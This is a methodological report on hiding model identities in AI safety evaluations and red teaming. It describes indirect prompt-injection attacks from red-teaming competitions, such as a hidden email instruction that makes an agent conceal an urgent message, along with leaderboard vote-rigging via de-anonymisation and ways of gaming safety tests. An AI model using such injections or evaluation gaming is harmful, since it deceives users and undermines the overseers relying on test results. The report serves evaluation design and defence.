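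Unblinded assessors overlooked failures, especially among patients who had received the new treatment. In the treatment groups, blinded assessors recorded 649 failures and unblinded assessors recorded 421, which is 35% fewer. In the control groups, unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer. This uneven leniency skewed the comparison between the groups, whereas equal leniency might have left it nearly intact.

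Very few verdicts had to change to produce the bias. In the typical trial, reclassifying 3% of patients would have removed it. In trials with the relevant data, the two sets of assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients. For the safety institute's 400 transcripts, 3% would be 12 verdicts. If a judge who trusted Denby wrongly cleared 12 of Otter's 30 failures, Otter's attack success rate would fall from 15% to 9%, the same as Kestrel's. This is the worst case, since every error goes in the same direction, but a routine check of how often judges agree might not catch it.

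A year later, the same group reported a similar result for outcomes measured on scales, such as the severity of an illness. In *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (2013), unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment effect by 68% across 16 trials, though the confidence interval ran from 14% to 230%.

The conflicting evidence comes from a much larger study, MetaBLIND. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) compared trials with and without blinding, using 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, each of which pooled trials on one medical question. It found no sign of exaggeration from unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes, with an average ratio of 1.01 (interval 0.86 to 1.18). Hróbjartsson co-authored this study too.

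In MetaBLIND, the blinded and unblinded assessors worked on different trials, which may also have differed in size, quality or patients. MetaBLIND counted some trials with unclear reports as unblinded, which could have diluted a real effect. The earlier studies compared blinded and unblinded assessors' verdicts on largely the same patients, much as an experimenter measures a label effect by changing only the name. But researchers who use two sets of assessors may be those who already suspect bias, so their trials may not be typical.

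Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies of blinding and separated comparisons within the same trial from comparisons between trials. The within-trial comparisons, from 83 trials, gave a ratio of 0.86 with an interval of 0.81 to 0.92. This is still an exaggeration, but much smaller than 36%. They rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate, and the certainty of the one between-trial comparison that adjusted for other flaws as very low.

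The within-trial evidence deserves more weight on whether knowing the treatment biases an assessor. MetaBLIND is a good reason not to assume that every unblinded result is badly wrong, but it still recommends blinding as a safeguard. Neither kind of evidence predicts the direction of the bias in AI evaluation. Doctors testing a treatment usually hope that it works, whereas red teamers hope to break the model and might therefore be too quick to count a vague reply as a success.

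### Loose and mechanical criteria

A criterion is mechanical if a program can apply it. In a cybersecurity test, for example, the organiser can hide a string on a computer and have a program check whether the model retrieved it. The program gives the same answer whatever the model is called. A loose criterion requires human judgement, such as rating the severity of a harmful reply from 1 to 5 or deciding whether a half-refusal counts as a failure. Knowing the model's name can influence these verdicts the most, because two honest judges could defend different scores.

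The medical evidence supports this distinction only weakly. In the 2012 study, the ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found a ratio of 1.01 in studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes, and clear exaggeration in studies of subjective outcomes alone. But the results for subjective outcomes came from the Hróbjartsson group's within-trial comparisons, so the study design may explain part of the gap. MetaBLIND found no clear pattern by degree of subjectivity. The main argument for mechanical criteria is therefore that a program cannot react to a name it never receives.

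Whether a name sways a judge depends on how readily the judge can check the answer, not just on whether a correct answer exists. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, the label "human" raised people's ratings of fallacious comments by almost a full point, even though a comment is equally fallacious whoever wrote it. Whether Otter's recipe for a poison would work is a question of chemistry, but a judge who isn't a chemist may rely on what they know about Denby.

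An organiser can tighten a loose criterion by splitting it into narrower questions. The institute could ask whether a reply names the right ingredient, gives a quantity and describes the steps in a workable order, instead of asking how dangerous it is. But a fully mechanical check can make the measurement worse. A program that counts every reply containing "I can't help with that" as a refusal would wrongly count a reply that opens with those words and then gives the recipe. Scoring severity and borderline harm will probably need human or AI judgement for some time, and hiding the model's name is most worthwhile for these scores.

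### Where testers choose to look

Names can also distort an evaluation before there is anything to score, by influencing which model red teamers attack first, which subjects they try and when they give up. Suppose Kestrel and Otter are equally flawed, and a team finds one flaw for every five hours of work on either. If the team expects trouble from Denby and spends 70 of its 100 hours on Otter, it will find 14 flaws in Otter and 6 in Kestrel. Even if a mechanical check confirmed every flaw, a reader who compared the totals would wrongly conclude that Otter was less safe.

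Nobody seems to have measured this effect in red teaming, but Huber and colleagues measured something similar when they recruited reviewers. They invited 3,300 researchers, and 821 agreed to review the paper. The acceptance rate was 38.5% when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. These rates presumably leave out researchers who never replied, since 821 is only a quarter of 3,300. Compared with naming nobody, naming Smith raised the rate by 7.8 percentage points, while naming Inoua lowered it by 2.2. The best-known AI models might likewise attract the most testers, since finding a flaw in a famous product earns more attention.

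Hiding names doesn't necessarily reduce reviewers' total effort. When a Finnish medical journal began hiding authors' names, 66% of its invitations led to a completed review, compared with 67% before, according to *Peer reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations and quality of reviews*. But these rates are averages over all authors, so they would have stayed the same if famous authors had lost reviewers and unknown ones had gained as many.

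Labels may also affect how much effort people put into an evaluation. In the fallacy experiment, participants who saw a "human" or "human with AI assistance" label took about 25 minutes on average, compared with 28 for everyone else, and they were the ones who rated the fallacious comments too highly. Trust may have made them less careful. Similarly, a tester who trusts Marlow could accept Kestrel's first refusal but try five more versions of the same question on Otter.

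Blinding the judge can't correct for testers trying harder to break some models than others, because the judge sees only the attacks the testers tried. The organiser can give testers the same number of hours and attempts for each model, and record how they use them. Testers can still save their best ideas for the model they distrust. Random code names could prevent this if the testers couldn't work out which model was which.

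## Can a model's identity be kept hidden?

Code names only work if the people or programs that see a model's replies can't tell which model wrote them. Working out which model is behind a code name is called de-anonymisation. Much of the research on it concerns Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, because it is the best-known blind comparison of AI models and a high ranking there is valuable publicity.

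### How Arena hides the names

In Arena's battle mode, a user types a prompt and the site sends it to two models picked at random. Their answers appear side by side without names. The user votes for the better one, and the site then reveals both names. Arena picks a new pair after every vote, even within the same chat, so knowing the last pair doesn't help the user identify the next.

According to Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), publicly available models usually have an equal chance of being drawn, but new and leading models can be drawn more often. One of the pair may also be an unreleased model that its developer is testing under a code name.

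Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that model i beats model j depends only on the gap between their ratings:

chance that i beats j = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(Q_i − Q_j)/s))

Q_i and Q_j are the two ratings, and s sets the scale. Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. Arena chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes together, so a vote between two models can also shift the position of a third.

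The easiest way to identify an anonymous model is to ask it. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) asked seven models "Who are you?", and each gave its name or its developer's more than 90% of the time. Arena therefore discards votes from conversations in which a model names itself. It also uses a language model to find prompts meant to expose a model's identity. In July 2025 this filter caught fewer than 4% of all votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), and since January 2026 the site has applied it more consistently. Neither measure removes votes from users who recognise a model from an ordinary answer.

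### Recognising a model by its words

Huang and colleagues tested how well a simple program could recognise any one of 22 models from Arena's leaderboard. For each prompt, the program learned from example answers how often the target model and the other models used each word, then predicted whether new answers came from the target. Half of them did, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

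On ordinary English prompts, the program was right 92% to 96% of the time for the seven models with detailed results. Word count alone gave 67% to 78% accuracy. Accuracy passed 95% for most models on the most revealing prompts, which included maths problems, coding tasks, questions in languages other than English and requests that break safety rules. Red teamers often make requests that break safety rules, so their transcripts may be unusually easy to recognise.

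The researchers then simulated a dishonest voter, using 1.7 million real votes from Arena. The program recognised the target with 95% accuracy, and the voter backed the target whenever the program recognised it and otherwise abstained. Moving the second-ranked model to first took 696 votes, moving the first-ranked model to second took 557, and moving the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127. Because the target rarely came up, the voter had to play about 45,000 rounds to cast the 696 votes. The researchers cast no false votes on the real site, and Arena's operators said at the time that they knew of no real attempts.

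*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a dishonest voter can waste far fewer rounds by also voting when the target model isn't playing. Arena fits all the ratings together, so a vote against a close rival still helps the target. In the paper's simulations, 20,000 votes raised the target by about 10 places on average if the voter used every round, and by about 4 if the voter acted only when the target appeared.

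Those figures assume that the voter always knows which models are playing. Poorer recognition weakened the manipulation but did not stop it. When the voter failed to recognise the models in 10% of rounds, using every round gained 8 places. At 50%, it gained 4 or 6 places, depending on the version of the strategy. Voting only on the target's own rounds was more fragile, and the gain from its best version fell from 5 places at 10% to 3 at 50%.

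Arena's defences mostly make dishonest voting harder. It already had bot detection and limits on how often one person could vote, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs when Huang and colleagues published their study. In September 2025 it also began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. Huang and colleagues found that a voter could evade one such filter by following the public ranking in rounds that didn't matter to their goal. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradicted past results, but even the strictest version let the target model rise 6 or 7 places.

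A safety institute with ten testers under contract faces little risk from fake voters. But each tester contributes much more to the result than an Arena user does, so it matters more if one of them recognises Otter.

### Newer tests of recognition

Image models are also easy to recognise. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, compared an unlabelled image with sample images that 22 models had made from the same prompt. They picked the right model 91% of the time, while guessing would have been right less than 5% of the time. With only one sample per model, they were right 62% of the time. The method doesn't require the voter to choose the prompt, and most image leaderboards don't let voters choose it.

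AI judges used to be much worse than purpose-built programs at identifying which model wrote a text. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) showed models single answers and asked which of five model families had written each one. The models named the right family 33.8% of the time when the model that wrote the answer was released before their own training cutoff, and 14.9% of the time when it was released later.

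Many of the models recognised over 90% of the answers from their own family, but this may have been little more than a tendency to name their own family. On maths answers, the GPT models had an F1 score of 0.37 for identifying GPT answers. F1 also penalises wrongly attributing other models' answers to GPT. If all nine models in the study wrote the same number of answers, a judge that always replied "GPT" would have scored 0.36.

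Current models are far better at identifying which developer's model wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. They gave other models one text at a time, without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right developer for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of those from the other eight developers. The two models usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT.

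An organiser who removes the names from a transcript can no longer assume that an AI judge doesn't know who wrote it. But a judge that can name the developer when asked may not use that knowledge while scoring. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, a program could recognise models from their selections alone, yet the blind judges showed no shared preference for their own.

A program may also identify a model by traces of the organiser's own set-up. In *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, Żatuchin (2026) trained a program to tell which of five commercial systems had answered a shopping or company question. It was right 97.84% of the time from the first 800 characters, and 95.79% from formatting alone. Żatuchin cut the answers to 800 characters because, in one part of the data, a length limit had stopped 83% of Gemini's answers mid-sentence but only 2% of GPT-5.2's. The program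 could have learned to spot the broken endings instead of the model. An institute that sets the same kind of limit might unknowingly make one of its models identifiable.

The program also failed when conditions changed. It identified none of 120 Grok answers as Grok's when they were collected separately with web search switched on. Similarly, a tester who knows Otter from Denby's app might not recognise it through the bare programming interface.

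### Removing the style

The obvious way to hide which model wrote an answer is to rewrite all the answers so that they sound alike. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr et al., 2026) tested this on answers from eight models, each from a different family. A program had to identify which model wrote each answer, and guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time.

| Change to the answers | Right model named |
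|---|---|
| None | 81% |
| Full paraphrase by a language model | 72% |
| Opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation removed | 67% |
| Both | 56% |

Even after the harshest treatment, the program was right more than half of the time, partly because models differ in the points they make as well as how they phrase them. Versions within a family were harder to tell apart. For pairs of Llama models, the program was right 61% to 72% of the time without any rewriting, where guessing would give 50%. An organiser may therefore find it easier to hide which Otter model is being tested than to hide that it is an Otter model.

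Rewriting can also damage what the judge is supposed to assess. Suppose Otter answers a question about a poison with a warning, a vague list of ingredients and one correct quantity. A paraphrase might drop the quantity, which makes the reply look safer than it was, or turn the list into clear steps, which makes it look more dangerous. The rewriting model might also refuse to repeat the content. If the judge is rating clarity or tone, removing the original style removes some of the evidence.

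Two studies of rewriting show a conflict between hiding who wrote a text and preserving the text itself. *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025) uses one language model to disguise another's answers. One version of its instructions requires the rewriter to keep the tone and sentence structure, although these can help to identify a model. In *I Am No One* (2026), which disguises human authors, rewriting cut a score for recognising the author from 66 to 26. Of the two rewriting models tested, the one that was better at hiding the author kept less of the original content.

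The trade-off between hiding a model's identity and preserving its output is easiest to see in images. Naseh and colleagues altered each picture slightly to make it resemble other models' work. The smallest change reduced recognition of the model from 90% to 75%, and the largest reduced it to 46%. The larger changes were also easier to see, so voters would be judging the alterations as well as the picture. Using only prompts for which the models produce similar pictures would avoid this, but it would also remove many of the differences voters are meant to compare.

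Arena uses a method it calls style control, which adjusts the ratings for features such as length and formatting but leaves the answers unchanged. This reduces the advantage of a popular style, but it doesn't stop a voter from recognising the model.

For red-teaming transcripts, the safest edits are those a program can make without changing the content, such as removing headings and bold type. If the institute also wants to rewrite replies, it can have the same judges score a sample in both original and rewritten form, separated by enough time or enough other transcripts that they don't remember the first version. A difference in scores could come from the disguise working or from the rewriting changing the content, so someone who knows the subject should also compare the two texts.

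### A tester's hunch

The programs in these studies were trained only to identify the model. A tester has other work to do, but may still come to feel that Model B "sounds like Otter". The programs' accuracy figures show how much identifying information the replies contain, but they don't measure how often a tester's hunch is right. The institute can forbid testers from running their prompts on named models to find a match, but no rule can prevent hunches.

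Results from Arena suggest that familiarity can affect votes even when models' names are hidden. Since March 2026, the site has turned 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to a model they chose, into blind battles. Arena found that votes in these battles favoured models from the same company as the one the user had chosen. It doesn't give a cause, but users may have recognised a style they liked, or a related model may have continued the conversation more smoothly. Arena now estimates this advantage and removes it from the ratings.

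A judge's wrong guess about which model they are reading can distort a score as much as a right one, because the judge reacts to the model they believe wrote the replies. Suppose five judges each score all 200 of Otter's replies. Three have no idea which model wrote them, and each counts 30 successful attacks, or 15%. The other two wrongly believe they are reading Kestrel, which they trust, so each excuses five borderline replies and reports 12.5%. The average falls to 14%, even though no judge identified Otter.

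The wrong guesses that Desai and colleagues found were not random, so they are less likely to cancel out than random ones would be. A judge who mistakes Kimi for Claude will tend to give Kimi whatever benefit or penalty the name "Claude" carries, and more judges of the same kind will repeat the error.

### Checking whether the blinding held

An organiser can check by asking every tester and judge to guess which model they had, before anyone reveals the names. Some guesses will be right by luck, so the organiser has to correct for chance:

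corrected score = (share correct − share expected by chance) ÷ (1 − share expected by chance)

Suppose an evaluation includes five equally likely models, and 52% of the guesses are right. Chance alone would give 20%, so the corrected score is:

(0.52 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.40

A score of 0 means that the evaluators did no better than chance, and 1 means that they were always right. The score would be 0.40 if evaluators knew the answer 40% of the time and guessed at random otherwise. Some evaluators may recognise a model and still rate it fairly, so a score of 0.40 doesn't mean that 40% of the ratings are biased.

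The correction matters most when one answer is much more common than the others. Naseh and colleagues also tested whether they could identify images from one particular model, and they were right 99% of the time. But only about one image in 22 came from that model, so answering "no" every time would have been right 95% of the time. The corrected score is about 0.8, which is high but less striking than 99%.

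A small sample also makes the score imprecise. If the 52% came from 50 independent guesses, the corrected score could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.23 to 0.57. Guesses by the same tester aren't independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

A single score can also hide a shared mistake. Clinical trials have the same difficulty, because patients on a placebo may all believe that they are getting the drug. In 2004 the biostatistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed a blinding index that treats each group of patients separately:

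blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all answers, including "don't know"

The index runs from −1, when everyone in the group guesses wrong, to 1, when everyone guesses right. A value near 0 is what random guessing would produce. For the institute's two chatbots, the two groups are the guesses about Kestrel and the guesses about Otter. Suppose it collects 40 guesses about each:

| Real model | Guessed Otter | Guessed Kestrel | Blinding index |
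|---|---|---|---|
| Otter | 30 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Kestrel | 30 | 10 | −0.50 |

Of the 80 guesses, 40 are right, exactly the number expected by chance, so the overall corrected score is 0. The separate indices show that most evaluators thought they were testing Otter, whichever model they had. If they distrust Denby, both attack success rates may be too high, even if the comparison between the two models is roughly fair. With five models, the organiser can make a similar but larger table, which would also show whether evaluators regularly mistake one model for another.

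Evaluators' guesses about which model they are judging can depend on when the organiser asks. A judge who has just marked 30 successful attacks may guess "Otter" because Otter has a bad reputation. The guess then results from the score, so even a correct guess is not evidence that the judge's belief affected the marking. The organiser can reduce this confusion by asking for a guess and a reason after the first few replies, and again at the end. But the early question may prompt people to start guessing, so it is better to ask it of only a random half of the evaluators and check whether their scores differ from the rest.

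## What do red teamers miss when they do not know which model they are attacking?

A blinded tester can't look up a model's known flaws, but real attackers can. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes them as tailoring their techniques to particular targets and defences. (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

How much red teamers miss when a model's name is hidden depends on how many attacks work only on one developer's models, and on how quickly they can find those attacks from the model's replies alone. Most of the evidence comes from two public competitions run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. The attackers saw only code names, and Gray Swan later published most of the results under the models' real names.

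### Why an attack may suit one developer's models

Before a conversation reaches a model, the developer's software adds markers to show which parts come from the developer, the user or a tool. Each developer trains its models on its own markers, so an attack that imitates one developer's format may not work on another developer's model.

Developers train new models to resist attacks that worked on old ones, so an attack can stop working from one version to the next. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that one technique succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had hardened using attacks found by an automated attacker. A tester who knew only that Model B was "a GPT" might waste days on the old technique.

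Many products also have filters, which are separate programs that check what goes into or comes out of the model and can change which model replies. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the developer's published account of how it tested the model) describes filters that pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one test on coding tasks, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses. Attackers succeeded in 9.26% of their attempts, but in none of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A tester who knew only the product's name would have attributed the successful attacks to the wrong model.

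A developer's models tend to share weaknesses because the developer reuses its formats and training methods. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) found similar patterns of vulnerability in Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and in GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. They also describe a reusable attack in which the attacker only had to swap in a new harmful request. It worked in 58%, 50% and 45% of scenarios on three of Google's Gemini models, and in 33% on both Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. So the attack worked best on Google's models, but someone who knew nothing about Gemini could still have used it to break the other two sometimes.

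Most successful attacks in that study were closely tailored to one model and one scenario, though a significant number worked widely with small changes.

### Two competitions under code names

The first competition ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models a total of 1.8 million times. The models acted as agents that could use simulated tools, such as a shop's ordering system or a clinic's patient records. In each of the 44 scenarios, the attacker tried to make the agent break a rule. For example, an agent acting as a medical clerk was not supposed to reveal another patient's records.

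About 62,000 attempts succeeded. According to Gray Swan (2025), attack success rates ranged from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B, and attackers broke every model in every scenario. Five participants tied for first place with 924 different successes each, so the organisers ranked them by speed. The tie suggests that these five found every available success without knowing the models' names.

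*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reported the results of the second competition, which had 464 participants, 13 models and about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The attackers could use only indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. In nearly all the scenarios, they also had to keep the user from noticing. In one scenario, a hidden instruction in a marketing email had to make an assistant mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of its summary.

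The success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They aren't comparable with the 2025 rates because the tasks and the definition of success had changed.

### A different set of code names for each attacker

In the first competition, each model had the same code name for every participant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "Aldebaran" and Llama 3.3 70B was "Capella". A participant who recognised Aldebaran, or noticed that Capella broke easily, could therefore tell everyone else. In *Agent Red-Teaming*, Croft describes a Gray Swan chat community of nearly 7,000 people who share tactics, so this could well have happened.

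The second competition gave each participant their own random set of code names. The site listed the models alphabetically by code name and preselected the first, so every model had the same chance of being the default. Dziemian and colleagues did this to reduce selection bias, where attackers pick some models more often for reasons unrelated to how weak they are. It probably also made tips between participants less useful, because if one person said "Model C" was easy, that name would refer to a different model for most of the others.

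This seems to have spread the attackers fairly evenly. Most models had between 130 and 160 different attackers, and models with more attackers did not clearly have higher success rates. Attempts were spread less evenly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the easiest model to break, received about 19,600, and Opus 4.5, the hardest, about 12,000. In the first competition, by contrast, the two hardest models received the most attempts. Totals there ranged from about 57,000 to 119,000 per model, excluding two models that joined late.

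Code names can keep a model's reputation from influencing attackers, but the attackers still notice which models are easier to break. They may return to an easy model for more successes, or keep attacking a hard one until they break it. Unequal numbers of attempts across models therefore don't show that the blinding failed.

In the second competition, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. One person contributed all 63 versions of an attack that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person, the results for several models might have looked noticeably better, whether or not the models had code names.

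### What happened when the attacks were tried on other models

After the second competition, Dziemian and colleagues measured transfer, which is how often an attack found on one model succeeds on another. For each combination of model and scenario they took up to nine successful attacks, giving a fixed set of 2,679. They then ran the set against all 13 models and two extra ones. (Models that couldn't process images skipped the attacks that needed them.)

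Opus 4.5 was again the hardest to break, and the attacks succeeded against it 2.5% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B was the easiest, at 53%. But the rate for Opus depended heavily on where an attack came from:

| Model on which attackers found the attacks | Attacks in the set | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | at least 12% | 12–69% |
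| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | more than 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

The "at least 50%" is how often attacks on the Claude and GPT models succeeded again when rerun on the model where they had first worked. This is partly a selection effect, because the researchers kept only attacks that had already worked once on that model. Those attacks would do better there than a random attack even if nobody had tailored them to the model.

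Attacks found on strong models worked on many other models, but those found on weak models often failed on strong ones. A team that developed all its attacks on Qwen and then tried them on Opus would have found none that worked. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) concludes that an attacker who cracks the most robust model can probably crack all the others.

That is plausible, but 44 attacks are a small sample, and participants could move between models. Someone might have broken Gemini first and then improved the attack until it also broke Opus. It would count as an Opus attack, and its success on Gemini would be unsurprising.

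These results also complicate the case against blinding. The attacks that broke Opus also worked on other developers' models, so a tester with a strong general attack could have succeeded without knowing the target was Opus. But weaker models had more attacks specific to them. Gray Swan was able to publish 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but not on any of the closed models, whose weights are private.

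### How a shared test set can hide a weak point

The 2.5% for Opus is about 67 successes out of 2,679 attacks. At least 22 of these successes came from the 44 attacks that attackers had found on Opus. Without those 44, Opus's rate would be at most 45 out of 2,635, or 1.7%.

An average over the whole set is therefore a poor guide to the 44 attacks that work best on Opus. They made up less than 2% of the set because Opus was hard to break, whereas 344 attacks came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 315 from Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. A criminal who found one of the 44 would keep using it rather than choose from the set at random.

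For its later test sets, Gray Swan selected attacks that work on many models. The set in Anthropic's July 2026 system card contained 1,130 attacks that had transferred well, and the September set contained 1,804. Selecting attacks this way makes a set more useful for comparing models, but it tends to remove attacks that work on only one model.

A shared set of attacks can also be unfair to the models that attackers used to develop it. Anthropic notes that models from the competitions typically do worse on the resulting tests because attackers had often tailored their attacks to them. Since September, it has reported results only for models that were not in the competitions. This removes the unfair penalty, but every model in the comparison then faces only attacks that people developed on other models.

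The results for Claude Opus 4.8 give a rough idea of what such a test can miss. These are the success rates that Anthropic published in July 2026, in the system card for its successor, Claude Opus 5:

| Test of Claude Opus 4.8 | Success per attempt |
|---|---|
| Shared set of transferable attacks | 0.5% |
| Automated attacker, computer-use tasks | 6.2–7.1% |
| Automated attacker, coding tasks | 7.0–17.4% |
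| Professional red teamers' attacks, web browsing | 17.8–31.5% |

Where the table gives a range, the two figures are for the model with and without extended reasoning. The tests used different scenarios, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring. The automated attacker had also practised on the same scenarios, which a real attacker usually couldn't do. Still, a reader who saw only the 0.5% figure would have a poor idea of how the model could fail.

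Opus 4.5 shows a similar spread. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in another Gray Swan test, with very strong attacks, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time and an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. Zou warns in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed tests give a false sense of security because the attacks don't adapt to the model.

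Testers miss these weak points because the set of attacks is fixed, not because the model's name is hidden. They could miss the same ones in Otter even if the safety institute told them its name, and they could find them while blinded if they were allowed to adapt their attacks. Using the same attacks on Kestrel and Otter treats them equally, but somebody still has to search each model for its own flaws.

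### What a blinded attacker keeps

A blinded tester can still notice from the replies that one model is different from the others. One participant in the 2025 competition told Croft that a general approach had worked on every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that after several wasted hours a fresh approach broke that model in ten minutes. Knowing the model's name might have saved some of those hours, but only if somebody had already published what worked on it.

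Attackers in the second competition could also read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause. A real attacker who plants instructions on a web page usually has neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents were to a single-turn attack.

That description is too strong if it includes attackers who know which model they are attacking. The participants knew more about the situation than a real attacker would, but the competition withheld the model's name, which a real attacker often knows. The first difference raises the success rate and the second lowers it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

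Some participants probably recognised the models despite the code names, since requests to break safety rules are among the prompts that reveal most about a model's identity. If many did, the competitions are weaker evidence than they appear to be about attackers who do not know their target.

### What a blinded attacker loses

Most obviously, red teamers miss the model's documentation. A tester who knows that Model B is Otter 2 can read Denby's system card, its instructions for programmers and its list of forbidden uses, and might learn that Otter has a filter for English requests or that Denby has never tested it with images. The organiser could share only some of this information without revealing which model it is.

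Testers also can't tell which attacks worked on the model's predecessors, and those attacks can be worth trying again. Anthropic's browser attacks, which testers first developed on Claude Opus 4.7, still succeeded on newer Claude models when the extra safeguards were off.

Practice on earlier models can also be nearly useless against a newer one. Gray Swan trained its automated coding attacker on earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer ones. In the July results, it succeeded in 7.0% to 17.4% of attempts on Opus 4.8 but about 0.3% on Claude Sonnet 5. A tester could not have predicted this difference just from knowing that both models were Claudes.

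Blinding rules out such practice anyway if the institute forbids its testers to run their prompts on named models.

Deeper access, such as to the model's weights, its private reasoning, or a version without safeguards, is harder to replace. The organiser can arrange some of this access without telling testers whose model it is. For the second competition, Gray Swan asked companies to switch off filters that were on by default, and the attackers never needed to know which companies had agreed. But weights come with details of the model's size and structure, which could identify it at once. Some developers are also restricting access whether or not testers know which model they have, and Anthropic now requires outside evaluators to leave its blocking filters on.

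Finally, a blinded tester can't ask the developer directly whether an odd reply is a known bug, or whether a filter or the model itself refused a request. The organiser can relay questions and answers under code names, but this is slower, and the answers may reveal who the developer is.

All of these losses take up testers' time, and in the second competition, successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. If the same held at the safety institute, a tester who spent 10 of 40 hours rediscovering known facts about Otter would end the week with about a quarter fewer successes. The loss could be smaller, because many successes in the competition were variations on one attack, and a tester's tenth version of a known trick adds little. It could also be larger if the missing knowledge would have led to a flaw that nobody finds by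 chance.

### Do informed attackers find more?

No published experiment seems to have compared red teamers who knew which model they were attacking with others who did not. Both Gray Swan competitions hid the models' names from everyone, so neither had an informed group. Their results show that attackers can find many flaws without knowing the names, but not how many more they would have found if they had known them.

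Companies also hire testers who know which model they are testing. Anthropic's September system card reports that one such firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests in tasks that involved exploiting known software flaws. The firm did not get a complete, working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and found no single method that worked across tasks. Without a blinded team on the same tasks, there is no way to tell from this result whether knowing the model's name helped.

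Knowing which model they are attacking probably helps red teamers on balance, because they can read its documentation and still do everything a blinded tester can. But the name can also mislead them. A tester who remembers the technique that broke GPT-5.1 may keep trying it on GPT-5.6, and one who has read that Claude models are hard to break may give up early. Blinded testers don't have these expectations unless they have guessed which model it is.

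An experiment could separate these effects by dividing testers at random into three groups. One group would see "Model B", another would see the real name, "Otter 2", and have time to read about it, and the third would see the false name "Kestrel 4" and read about that instead. If the second group found more flaws than the first, the name and its documentation would be useful overall. The third group's results would show how much a wrong belief harms testing.

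The experiment should count distinct flaws and rate their severity, because the attack success rate could be misleading. An informed tester who skips the easy, well-known attacks and spends the week on a difficult new one might have a lower success rate but a more important result.

The study would also need many testers, or a design in which each person tests one model knowing its name and another without knowing it. Skill varies so much that one exceptional tester could decide the outcome. If the institute put five testers in each group and the best of them happened to be in the blinded one, it might conclude that not knowing the model's name helps testers.

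## Does hiding names stop developers from gaming results for reputation?

A high score in a well-known evaluation is valuable advertising, so developers have a reason to raise their scores without making their models better or safer. Hiding names can stop a judge from favoring a developer for its fame. But most ways of gaming an evaluation change the model's replies or which results the public sees, and a blinded judge can't correct for either.

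### What a developer can do

Suppose Marlow wants Kestrel to look good in the safety institute's test. It has several options:

| What Marlow could do | Does blinding the judge prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Train Kestrel on questions like the institute's | No. The replies score better under any name. |
| Submit a more cautious version than the one it sells | No. The judge scores whatever version the institute received. |
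| Submit many versions and publicise the best result | No. Each score may be fair, but readers see only the best one. |
| Run the test itself under easier conditions | No. The institute's judges aren't involved. |
| Press the institute for a better result | Partly. The judge can't favour Kestrel, but a manager who knows the names could still delay or soften the report. |

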